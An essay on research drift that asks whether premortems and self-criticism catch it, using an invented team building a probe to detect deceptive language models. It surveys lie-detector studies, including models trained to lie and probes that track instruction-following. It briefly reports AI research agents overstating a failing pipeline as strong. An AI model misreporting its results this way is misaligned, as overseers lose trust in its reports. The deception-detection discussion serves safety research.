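# Premortems, devil's advocacy and self-red-teaming as checks on research drift: how they work and what the evidence shows

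## What research drift is and what a check on it must do

Research drift occurs when a researcher starts a project to solve one problem (the *intended problem*) and, without noticing, ends up working on a different and usually easier one (the *substitute problem*). Drift involves no dishonesty, and the measurements can be accurate, the statistics sound, and the resulting paper a good treatment of the substitute problem.

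Several practices might expose research drift. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. A devil's advocate argues against a proposal regardless of their own view. In red-teaming of research, a study's authors, or critics they recruit, deliberately look for what is wrong with the study or its plan. Most experiments on these practices tested whether they improve judgement in general, which is a broader question than whether they expose a substituted problem.

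Research plans change often, and often for the better. Drift is by definition unnoticed, so a change that the team declares is not drift. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) set out to help catch language models that deceive people. Deception usually implies intent, which is hard to establish in a model, so they say they will detect only "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. They also list what this leaves out, including deceptive intent and true statements that mislead. A reader can then judge how much of the larger problem the smaller one covers. The same change would have been drift if the team had not noticed it and so could not have told readers what was left out.

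The same goes for a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the intended problem. Most empirical research needs one. Using a proxy becomes drift when the team forgets that it is a stand-in and treats its results as answers to the original question. It is still drift if one member notices the gap but says nothing, because the project carries on as before.

Psychologists have described something similar to research drift in single judgements. In a 2002 passage that the LessWrong writer Hazard quotes, Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed that people faced with a difficult question often answer an easier one, "usually without being aware of the substitution". Researchers have months in which to make the same substitution during a project.

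### The error of the third kind

Statisticians have long had a name for the outcome of research drift, an "error of the third kind". A hypothesis test can err by rejecting a true hypothesis (the first kind) or by failing to reject a false one (the second kind). In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957) added a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Kimball thought consultants made this error in good faith and more often than anyone realised.

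In one of Kimball's cases, an engineer brought a busy statistician a list of nineteen particle sizes. His method could not detect particles smaller than 0.7, and he wanted the mean and variance of the whole distribution. The statistician gave him a paper on truncated normal distributions, and both were satisfied. But the engineer had let the particles settle in a liquid, so the elapsed time fixed each size, and what varied was the percentage of particles larger than that size. The sizes were therefore not a sample, and the data required a different method. The error surfaced only because one of the engineer's statistics fell far outside the range of a table in the paper. He checked his arithmetic, found nothing wrong and reluctantly went back to the statistician. Kimball remarks that the error might easily have gone unnoticed indefinitely. In another case, a statistician learned by chance,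 at a seminar that he and the man he had advised both attended, that his advice over the telephone had answered the wrong question.

The management scholars Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, later defined the error more formally as the probability of solving the wrong problem in place of the right one. Mitroff and Bonoma (1978), in *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, applied the definition to science, as the probability of conducting the "wrong" experiment when one should have conducted the "right" one. They argue that careful design doesn't protect against this, because the usual checks on an experiment's validity begin only after the researcher has chosen a theoretical perspective, the variables, the subjects and what will count as data. Even a well-run randomised experiment has no built-in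 defence against an error of the third kind. This error is strategic, whereas errors of the first and second kind are tactical, because they arise in solving a problem that someone has already defined.

Their example is a mental health administrator with firm data on new community services. The services divert 10 per cent of expected hospital admissions and cut the cost per patient, but very many patients relapse. Someone who assumes the services are cheap and effective will read the data as a case for expanding them, while someone who assumes they are cheap and ineffective will see a case for upgrading or closing them. A more precise count of diverted admissions would not show which reading is right.

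Calling an error of the third kind a probability suggests more precision than anyone has, because estimating it requires knowing which problem is the right one. Mitroff later conceded something close to this in *Dirty Rotten Strategies* (Mitroff and Silvers, 2009), which holds that people can never be sure whether they are working on the wrong problem, though there are warning signs. Research drift is a more modest idea and easier to check. One only has to compare the current work with the problem the team started with, which is even easier if someone wrote that problem down. A team can also make an error of the third kind without drifting, by sticking to a badly chosen problem, or drift by luck from a poor problem to a better one.

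### An example: the deception probe

The team in this example is invented, but all its steps have counterparts in published work. It wants to know whether a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, reveal that the model is deceiving its overseers. Months later, the team is measuring how well a probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, separates true from false statements that the team told the model to make.

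The team begins by looking for examples, because a probe has to learn from behaviour that someone has labelled honest or deceptive. It is interested in strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome. Chat models rarely do this on request in their ordinary helpful persona, so the team, like many others, casts the model as a character with a reason to lie. This produces plenty of examples, but it is unclear whether a model playing a liar is trying to fool anyone, since an actor playing one is not.

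The team next relabels its data by whether the model said something it knows to be false, because falsehood is much easier to identify from a transcript than intent. Smith and colleagues consider the same change and find two advantages. Deceivers need to be able to state falsehoods, and falsehoods are far easier to elicit than schemes. However, a lie detector scores only assertions, as researchers at Anthropic point out, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

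The role-play scenes are also long and messy, so the team replaces them with short factual questions and an instruction to answer honestly or falsely, which makes labelling nearly automatic. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses such labels, counting a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. That study also tests its probes on other types of lie, which the invented team has not yet done. Finally, the team adopts a score, the probability that the probe ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, and this score becomes the subject of its weekly meetings.

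Each of these steps is reasonable, because it solves a real problem left by the previous one. But the team compared each step only with the one before it, not with the original question.

The drift can be large. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning showed that they believed otherwise. For detectors that read activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. On one model, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, where chance is again 0.5, because they had largely been tracking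 whether the model followed instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues also observe that some probes are called deception probes but were trained as lie detectors. The developers may have known about this mismatch.

Other evidence is more favourable to the substitute problem. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found in a single model that probes trained on instructed deception reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on spontaneous deception. Newer probes trained on broader data, such as those of Hollinsworth and colleagues, outperform earlier ones. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can properly test such generalisation without examples of strategic deception that researchers can label with confidence, though they do not predict that it will fail. The invented team may therefore have built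 something useful, but it has still drifted, because it believes it has measured something it has not.

### Four things that have to happen

Suppose a research team holds a critical review in its sixth month. The review can change something only if someone thinks of an objection and says it aloud, and the others believe it and act on it.

Thinking of what could be wrong with one's own project is harder than it looks. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, an article on management consulting, describes how specialists each see the same situation as a problem in their own field, so that an industrial engineer finds an inefficient flow of materials. Similarly, people who build probes, when asked what could be wrong with their project, tend to think of faults in the probe, such as the wrong layer of the network or too few training examples. Methods for restating the problem are meant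 to counter this tendency.

People can think of an objection and still not voice it. A new team member may notice a gap in the first week and assume that senior members dealt with it long ago. An objection that circulates in the field can also go unspoken within a team. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that participants placed simple transcripts of instructed deception among their lower-rated ideas for evaluating detectors, but someone on a team using such transcripts still has to raise the objection to its own dataset in a meeting.

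The team must also believe the objection, and its leader has answers ready. The leader can say that other groups use the same kind of data, that the role-play scenes were worse, and that harder tests will come later, all of which is partly true. A team that believes the objection may still consider its six months of work and its deadline, add a sentence to the paper's limitations section and carry on. If that sentence were candid enough, it would end the drift, because the team would have declared the change, but the team would be no closer to solving the problem it set out to solve.

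All four things must happen for the review to correct drift, so their probabilities multiply. For illustration, if each happened 80 per cent of the time when the earlier ones had, the review would correct about 41 per cent of drifted projects (0.8⁴).

Experiments on critical practices usually don't measure how often people notice a substitution when there is one. Many count the reasons people produce, which is relevant to how well they think of objections, but this gives a complaint about sample size the same weight as one about asking the wrong question. Others measure confidence, but a team can rightly become less confident that its probe will reach a score of 0.95 without asking whether the score matters. Others measure decision quality, but the experimenter normally sets the problem and judges the decisions as solutions to it, so participants have little chance to notice that it is the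 wrong problem. These measures can still show that a practice makes people more thoughtful or better calibrated.

### Why a long list of objections may tell a team little

Detection involves two rates. The *hit rate* is how often a check reports drift when there is drift, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often it reports drift when there is none. Bayes' rule combines them with the chance of drift before the check. Write *p* for that prior chance, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

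chance of drift after an alarm = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If 30 of 100 projects have drifted, a check with a hit rate of 0.6 flags 18 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4, it also flags 28 of the 70 sound projects, so only 18 of its 46 alarms are right, and an alarm raises the probability of drift from 0.30 to 0.39. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, it flags only 7 sound projects, so 18 of its 25 alarms are right, and an alarm raises the probability to 0.72.

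| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of drift after an alarm | Chance of drift after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | (the alarm always sounds) |

How much an alarm changes the estimate depends on the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate. A more zealous critic who catches 90 per cent of drifted projects but also objects to 60 per cent of sound ones again leaves the team at 0.39 after an objection, although his silence would be more reassuring. The critic in the last row objects to everything, so he catches every drifted project but his objections carry no information.

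A long list of objections can easily fall in that last row. If a facilitator asks for ten reasons why the project might fail, the team will produce about ten whether or not it has drifted, so the length of the list mostly reflects the request. Many of the objections ("the sample is small", "this may not generalise") fit almost any study, so adding more of them leaves the ratio near one.

Researchers who build probes report both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements by AI agents caught 18.9 per cent of the offending runs at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of neutral turns, and 56.8 per cent when the threshold allowed 2 per cent. Measuring these rates for a premortem or a devil's advocate would require a set of projects known to have drifted and a set known to be sound. Such trustworthy examples are scarce,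 which is the same problem that Smith and colleagues describe for deception.

A team without those figures can still ask whether an objection would be just as easy to raise if the project were on course. "The dataset is too small" would be. "A model that merely followed instructions would give us the same score" is more informative, because the team can test it, and a probe that really tracked deception would pass the test. The formatting test of von Klinski and colleagues is close to an experimental version of that objection, and nearly all the earlier probes failed it.

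## Premortems: explaining a failure that has not happened yet

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem to help teams think of objections to a plan and say them aloud. The leader announces that the project has already failed and everyone explains why, whereas in an ordinary review the leader asks what might go wrong. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) set out the procedure in two pages of the *Harvard Business Review*, and clinics, nuclear sites and government officials have since adopted it.

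### The procedure

Klein's version takes place at the start of a project and has five steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone independently writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep back because raising them might be impolitic.
4. Each person, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason that nobody has read yet. The round continues until the whole list is on record.
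5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

The Savannah River nuclear site adopted the exercise soon after Klein's article appeared. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by a group of US Department of Energy contractors, describes the site's procedure. The facilitator describes a failure so bad that former colleagues avoid each other's eyes in the street. Participants then write in silence, which can last 20 minutes and ends when fewer than a fifth of them are still writing. The report suggests adding a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. It also recommends that the briefing cover the first period of operation as well as design and construction, so that people think of faults that would appear only in use.

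The scope of the briefing matters for research drift, because people explain the failure of the project as it was described to them. If the leader of the deception team describes a plan to train a probe, test it and publish the score, the team will think of a weak probe, a flawed test and a rejected paper. If the briefing also described someone using the probe to monitor a model, the team could at least imagine the probe missing a deception.

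Timing also limits premortems, because they take place at the start of a project, before any drift has occurred. A team could hold another one in the sixth month, but EFCOG recommends an early date because people then feel less guilty about naming risks that might sound like criticism of a colleague. By the time a project has drifted, naming the problem means criticising months of somebody's work.

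### Why it might work

Klein argues that premortems work by freeing the imagination of knowledgeable people and legitimising their doubts, according to the psychology paper *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*.

Assuming that a failure has already happened is supposed to help people imagine its causes. The failure must have had a cause, so a team keeps looking for one instead of arguing about how likely failure is or dismissing it as unlikely. Psychologists use the term *prospective hindsight* for explaining a future event as if it had already happened.

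A premortem makes doubts legitimate because the leader asks for them. McDermott (2023), who once worked for Klein, remembers a premortem in which a new graduate felt pressure to say something insightful to belong in the room. In most meetings, the pressure to belong encourages people to keep quiet. Two decades later, in a class Klein taught, the audience noticed flaws in a plan but said nothing when he simply asked for comments.

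Klein's best example also concerns speaking up. A team was building algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting said that one algorithm would not easily fit on the laptops used in the field, so the software would take hours when users needed quick results. The developers turned out to have a powerful shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. The team adopted it and the project succeeded. This success story comes from the method's inventor, but it is plausible. However, people in the room already knew about the fault and the remedy. In research drift, usually nobody has noticed the fault, so permission to speak would not bring it to light.

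People can criticise freely in a premortem partly because the project itself is not at stake, but this also limits what the exercise is likely to change. Koller and Lovallo, who write on corporate strategy, place the premortem after the decision to go ahead and say it is designed only to reduce the risks, not to change that decision. Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), guessed that a premortem would generally not cause a team to abandon its plan but would probably lead to useful tweaks. A team that has drifted, however, may have to throw out its dataset and return to its original question, which is much closer to abandoning the plan than to tweaking it.

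Even this limited safety can be hard to arrange. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that the results of a premortem in government may leak, and that participants may use the exercise to water down a strategy. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. A research team that did the same would have no record of the session to compare its later work with.

### Where the 30 per cent comes from

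Accounts of the premortem often credit it with a 30 per cent improvement, a figure that goes back to an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). According to Klein, they found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

In hindsight, an event is normally both past and certain. Mitchell and colleagues studied separately how each of these affected people's explanations. The economist Collins points out in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality or correctness. Certainty also affected explanations more than whether the event was in the past or the future, and explanations of events imagined as certain were longer and relied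 more on specific episodes. In a premortem, the leader's insistence that the project has failed therefore probably matters more than asking people to imagine themselves in the future.

Later authors described the result even less accurately. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) dropped the word "correctly" but kept the improved "ability to identify the reasons". *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study in health clinics, credits prospective hindsight with a 30 per cent gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, which would make it a forecasting method. Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Premortem* changes the figure to "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which is worse than random guessing between two outcomes.

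More reasons could still help a team notice drift, but probably not by much. Suppose each reason independently has a 2 per cent chance of mentioning the substituted problem. The chance that at least one reason mentions it is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, with ten reasons and 1 − 0.98¹³, or about 23 per cent, with thirteen. If everyone on the team sees the project the same way and nobody thinks of the substitution, the chance per reason is zero and three more reasons don't help.

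### What the experiments measured

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem on 178 university students, who assessed a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 influenza. The five conditions included the premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. In Collins's account, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then proposed solutions, and their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group.

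Nobody knows how well that plan would have worked, so the experiment cannot show that the lower confidence was more accurate. The recovery in confidence is a worry for anyone using a premortem to guard against drift, because a team that lists and fixes the faults of its probe may simply become more confident in its answer to the substitute problem.

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring a hit rate, because they used a case where they knew what had gone wrong. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse, and to recommend changes. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method a team had used, scored each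 risk for creativity and plausibility and counted it as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 on both. It also checked whether the teams had found the "black swans", the potentially catastrophic risks that planners had missed in the real case.

The premortem teams found more quality risks, suggested better changes and identified more of the black swans. Gallop's (2018) dissertation on the same research, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests. This is the best evidence that a premortem can reveal a real fault that experts had overlooked, but it is fairly thin, since 101 people in teams of that size make only 17 to 25 teams. Every team worked on a plan with serious hidden risks, so the experiment doesn't show how many catastrophes a premortem team would find in a sound plan. The experimenters also set the goal, a torpedo with a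 working proximity fuse, so no team had a chance to discover that it was the wrong goal.

Veinott's group at Michigan Technological University later measured what people did as well as what they listed. *Premortem light* (2016) describes 48 officer cadets who tackled six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. They used a short premortem for half of the challenges and their usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, they made better plans and fewer errors, and they fixated less during problem solving, without taking longer overall. The final analysis, of 52 cadets, again found fewer fouls and less fixation.

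Fixation is the closest thing to drift in these experiments, since in both cases people carry on with an approach they ought to question. The cadets' task was easier in one respect, because they knew what counted as completing a challenge and would soon notice if their approach wasn't working. The probe team would find this harder to notice, because its approach works very well by the team's own score.

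The group ran two more experiments to compare the premortem with asking for a worst-case scenario. In one, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the number of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly between the methods. In the other, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan. The premortem produced more reasons, and groups produced more solutions than individuals. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons. This difference is more useful for detecting drift than the totals are, because it suggests that the wording of the imagined failure affects where people look for its cause.

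EFCOG analysed 39 premortems from Savannah River, which uses them routinely. They identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each. For projects with a risk register, 313 of the 425 risks on the registers (74 per cent) came from the premortem and the rest from later reviews. However, the analysis had no comparison group, and because the premortem came first, later reviews could add only the risks it had missed. Every session produced at least 11 risks, so a premortem that raises objections is not in itself a sign that the project is in trouble.

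### Blaming the outside world

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) presents the most serious challenge to the premortem as a check on drift. It reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. In the main studies, 937 people predicted basketball playoffs, 708 made fantasy football predictions and 615 set themselves health goals. The 85 people in the pilot solved anagrams. Everyone except the health group was paid according to the outcome.

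Participants first made a prediction or set a goal. Some then imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it (a premortem). Others did the same for a good outcome (a "preparade", in Gandhi and colleagues' term) or for an outcome that the instructions did not describe as good or bad. Some did no exercise. Participants also rated their confidence and had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing more research or updating a prediction.

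The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it strengthened another bias, because people who did it put more of the blame for failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to act to improve their results.

These samples are larger than those in any other premortem experiment, and three of the four studies were preregistered. However, the work has had little scrutiny in print. Gandhi's curriculum vitae (2025) lists a conference talk, a poster and two prizes for it, but no journal article. The confidence result may also be less reliable than it looks. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) reports a failure to replicate a similar effect among students who listed reasons they might do badly in an exam.

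Blaming circumstances is sometimes right. Basketball results do depend on injuries and luck, and perhaps the people imagining success gave themselves too much credit. But whichever group was biased, announcing a failure turns people's attention away from their own choices, which is what matters for research drift. Planning a task backwards from its goal has a similar tendency. In the four experiments of *Backward planning*, people who used this method predicted later completion times, apparently in part because they paid more attention to obstacles, interruptions and competing demands. Even Klein's two examples of unusually frank answers, given at a large company, fit the pattern. One executive said that a sustainability project had "failed" because interest waned when the chief executive retired, and another blamed a change in government policy.

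Suppose the leader of the probe team now does a premortem alone. The leader writes that the project failed because the company withdrew access to the model, another group published first, and reviewers wanted results on larger models. All of these could happen, but none involves the leader's decision to treat instructed falsehoods as deception, which was entirely within the leader's control. The leader finishes the exercise less confident and apparently more realistic, but keeps collecting instructed falsehoods. The Alliance for Decision Education advises users to discard any scenario over which they have no control. Doing so would shorten the leader's list, but it would not add the decision about instructed falsehoods.

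Getting people to blame their own choices would not be enough either, because they can blame the wrong choice. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports that when AI agents carrying out research tasks got poor intermediate results, they attributed them to the training settings or the length of training and did not question the approach. Training settings are fully under an agent's control, but adjusting them cannot rescue a bad approach. In one run, an agent described its pipeline as in a "strong state" when its average return was about 17, against 3,395 for the baseline. These agents are not people, and they were explaining real setbacks rather than imagined ones, but a human team that spends a month moving its probe to a different layer of the network is doing much the same thing.

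### Would a team do better?

Defenders of the premortem can reply that Klein designed it for teams, while Gandhi and colleagues tested individuals thinking about their own predictions and goals. This reply is partly convincing, because a colleague who wants to protect their own reputation should still be willing to blame the leader's framing, and might even be more willing. In Klein's laptop example, the person who raised the problem was apparently not one of the developers.

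But the evidence for the reply is weak. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott had 43 students evaluate a university's response to a security breach, using a premortem either alone or with group discussion. The two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on confidence or on how well people thought they understood the plan. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the researchers did not record whom or what the students blamed. Gallop and colleagues compared teams only with other teams, so none of these experiments shows whether a team blames circumstances less than an individual does.

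A team may well share the problem. The probe team's members have spent months with the same dataset and the same weekly score. If they all believe that the score measures deception, none of them will write otherwise in the silent round, however safe they feel speaking up. Everyone on the team can also easily blame reviewers, rival groups and model providers, since these are all outside it. Savannah River's wild card is a better answer, provided that the outsider is told the project's original purpose. Someone who hears only the current plan will look for faults within that plan.

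### Announcing a different failure

Another reply is to keep the premortem but change the failure that participants explain. If they hear only that "the project failed", they may judge it by its present standard of success. A drifted project may well meet that standard, but the standard is wrong. The probe team would explain why its probe got a low score, when the danger is that the probe gets an excellent score and does not detect deception.

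A leader could instead announce that the project *succeeded and it did not matter*. The probe scored 0.97, a good conference accepted the paper, and two years later nobody is any better at catching a model that deceives its overseers. The explanations that come most readily are now different, as these invented answers show:

| Announcement | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| "The project failed." | We had too few examples. We used the wrong layer. We lost access to the model. |
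| "The project succeeded and it did not matter." | The probe detected instructions to lie. Models can deceive without saying anything false. Nobody read the paper. |
| "Developers used the probe as we intended, and it missed the deception." | The probe detected instructions to lie. The model misled people with true statements. Our liars were only playing a part. |

The second announcement still lets the team blame the outside world by saying that nobody read the paper or that companies preferred a rival method. The third rules out those excuses by stipulating that people used the result. It also has to name the problem the work was meant to solve, so whoever writes it must remember that problem. If the team has forgotten it, the leader will announce that the probe "missed the false statements", and the team will return to discussing layers.

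Nobody appears to have tested either alternative to "the project failed". In the closest experiment, also by Keysor and colleagues, 53 students imagined that a plan had completely failed, imagined that it had completely succeeded (a "promortem"), or did an unrelated task. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than the others, and only they differed from the control group. But the students who imagined success only had to explain why the plan had worked, not why its success was worthless, and the same is true of the preparade. The comparison with worst-case scenarios is somewhat encouraging, because changing the wording there did change the kinds of reasons people gave.

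The alternative wordings could also produce a very high rate of false alarms, because almost any piece of research might succeed and not matter, and a clever team can always say why. To measure that rate, an experimenter could give several teams descriptions of drifted and sound projects, vary the wording of the announcement, and count how many teams identified the substitution in the drifted projects and how many wrongly reported one in the sound projects. Each description would have to include the original problem, since teams could not otherwise tell whether the project had drifted from it.

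Researchers have recently tried premortem prompts on language models, but they have not run this test. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models list the harms an answer might do, analyse the consequences and only then write the answer. With this prompting alone, one model's average harmfulness score on professional ethics questions fell from 3.38 to 2.17 on a five-point scale, while a plain instruction to be safe lowered it to 2.64. This suggests that imagining failures can improve a response when the kind of failure to look for is already known, which is not the case for a team whose research has drifted.

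Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models forecast events many times over and identified the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed and which could have changed the conclusion. They also asked models to predict those questions in advance for 15 events from a public forecasting site, using 11 different prompts, one of them a premortem. The pooled predictions matched the actual points of disagreement less often than a random reshuffling of the same questions would have. The premortem prompt may have done better than the other ten, and the models predicting the disagreements lacked the search results that the forecasters had. Still, the models readily produced sensible-looking lists of questions that were mostly wrong.

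## Considering the opposite and listing reasons against oneself

*Considering the opposite* means stopping to ask how a belief could be wrong or how the contrary could be true. One person can do it alone, without the team and leader that a premortem needs. Psychologists have tried versions of this technique since the 1970s as a remedy for overconfidence, hindsight bias and one-sided reading of evidence.

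### How one explanation crowds out the others

People who explain how something might be true come to think it more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe a 1977 experiment in which Ross and colleagues gave people the case histories of psychiatric patients and had them explain why a patient might later have committed suicide, for example, or contributed to the Peace Corps. Participants knew the event was hypothetical, yet they judged it more likely after explaining it. Later experiments found the same effect for elections, sports and people's own performance, and in one the effect lasted at least a week.

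One account of this, by the psychologist Koehler, is that explaining a possibility turns it into a *focal hypothesis*. The person temporarily assumes it is true, searches for evidence with that assumption in mind, and judges how well the evidence fits. The fit is often quite good, but the person doesn't ask whether the same evidence would fit another hypothesis equally well, and so overrates the focal one.

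On this account, people can be biased without being vain or stubborn. Telling them to be fair may not help much, because someone who considers only one possibility can sincerely believe they are being fair. A useful prompt has to give them a competing possibility to consider.

Researchers often explain their projects to funders, reviewers and new colleagues. Each time the deception team explains how its probe will catch a deceptive model, it may become more confident that the probe will work, just as participants in the 1977 experiment judged an outcome more likely after explaining how it could happen.

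### Supplying an alternative

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared prompting people to consider the opposite possibility with asking them to be fair. One of their two experiments was about how people take in new evidence on a social issue, which they tend to read as support for what they already think. The other was about how people test an impression of someone's personality. The researchers prompted participants to consider the opposite through explicit instructions and through materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. An explicit instruction might, for instance, ask readers whether they would rate a study's methods as highly if it had found the reverse.

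In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. That instruction made it more obvious what the experimenters wanted, so a wish to please them is unlikely to explain the difference.

Hirt and Markman asked whether the alternative people consider has to be the opposite of what they believe. In their first study, 307 students read about two fire fighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, and saw each one's four answers on a test of preferences for risky or cautious actions. Both had given two risky and two cautious answers, so the data showed no link between riskiness and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better fire fighters, why they might make worse ones, or why there might be no relationship. Others explained two of these possibilities in turn, while a control group did mathematics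 problems. Everyone then rated what they believed the relationship was, from 1 (highly negative) through 7 (none) to 13 (highly positive).

| What students explained | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.24 |
| A negative relationship | 5.87 |
| No relationship | 8.10 |
| A positive relationship | 10.12 |
| Any two of these (six groups) | 8.24 to 8.93 |

Explaining a positive or negative relationship moved the ratings by about two points, and explaining a second possibility removed the effect. Explaining "no relationship" as the second possibility worked as well as explaining the direct opposite. Students who had explained "negative" and "none" gave much the same ratings as those who had explained "positive" and "none", so they were not just averaging their two explanations. They also had not become confused and retreated to the middle of the scale, because their ratings stayed above 7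 and they were as confident as everyone else. When they justified their ratings, they were as likely to mention a relationship they had not explained as one they had, apparently because explaining one alternative had led them to look for others.

This is encouraging for detecting research drift, because a drifted team does not know which alternative it has missed. If thinking about one alternative leads people to others, the prompt doesn't have to name the right one. However, in Hirt and Markman's third study, the effect depended on how plausible the alternative seemed, and a team that has spent six months on a question may find it very implausible that it has been studying the wrong thing.

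The experimenters had also created the students' bias only minutes earlier. The second explanation undid that bias, bringing the students back to roughly what the control group believed, but it did not shift a belief they already held before the experiment. The probe team's belief that its score measures deception is more like one of those existing beliefs.

### Both sides of the wrong question

The three relationships in the fire-fighter study are all answers to the same question, how riskiness relates to success. A student could consider all three carefully without wondering whether riskiness was the right trait to study.

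The same thing can happen to a researcher who considers the opposite of a result. Suppose the probe team believes that its probe separates true statements from false ones with a score of 0.97. The team can test the possibility that it doesn't by looking for statements that appear in both the training and test data, repeating the run with new statements, and asking a colleague to check the code. If the result holds up, the team is right to trust it more. But whether the probe separates true from false statements is a question about the substitute problem, and the team can answer it without learning anything about strategic deception. The team may even become more attached to its project because it has been so self-critical.

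Proposing an alternative explanation for a result can reveal more than denying it. For example, a team could accept a probe's score but propose that the probe detects whether the model followed instructions, rather than whether its statements are false. Von Klinski and colleagues showed that this was largely true of several published probes. A team that thought of this explanation would learn something important but could still drift, because even a probe that tracked falsehood would miss a model that misled its overseers with true statements. To find that gap, someone has to propose a different research question.

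### Three reasons or twelve

A researcher listing objections has to decide how many to list. A longer list is somewhat more likely to include the substituted problem, but *Integrating Temporal Biases* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2004) reported an experiment in which longer lists backfired.

The participants were 227 psychology students, who answered questions about a real exam either 28 days before it, a few minutes before it, or just after learning their grades. Some first listed 3 or 12 things that might lead them to do well, others listed 3 or 12 things that might lead them to do poorly, and a control group listed nothing. Students who already had their grades listed what might have led to success or failure. Students asked for 12 things listed 9.9 on average and rated the task's difficulty at 9.1 on an 11-point scale, compared with 4.0 for those who listed 3. The students then rated how likely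 they were to succeed, again on 11-point scales.

| When | What students listed | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days before | Nothing | 8.2 |
| 28 days before | 3 reasons for failure | 6.9 |
| 28 days before | 12 reasons for success | 7.0 |
| Minutes before | Nothing | 7.0 |
| Minutes before | 3 reasons for success | 8.2 |
| Minutes before | 12 reasons for failure | 8.0 |

Just before the exam, students who had struggled to list 12 reasons for failure were about as confident as those who had easily listed 3 reasons for success. Both groups were more confident than students who had listed no reasons. Four weeks earlier, students who listed 12 reasons for success were about as doubtful as those who listed 3 reasons for failure.

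Sanna and Schwarz attribute this to the *ease-of-retrieval effect*, in which people treat the difficulty of thinking of examples as evidence in itself. A student who struggles to come up with a ninth way to fail concludes that failure isn't very likely. Schwarz and colleagues introduced the idea in a 1991 study in which people who recalled 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled 6.

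The practical rule would be to ask for two or three objections and stop before people struggle to think of more. A facilitator who keeps people writing until almost everyone has run out of ideas, as at Savannah River, might unintentionally reassure them.

#### Does the effect hold up?

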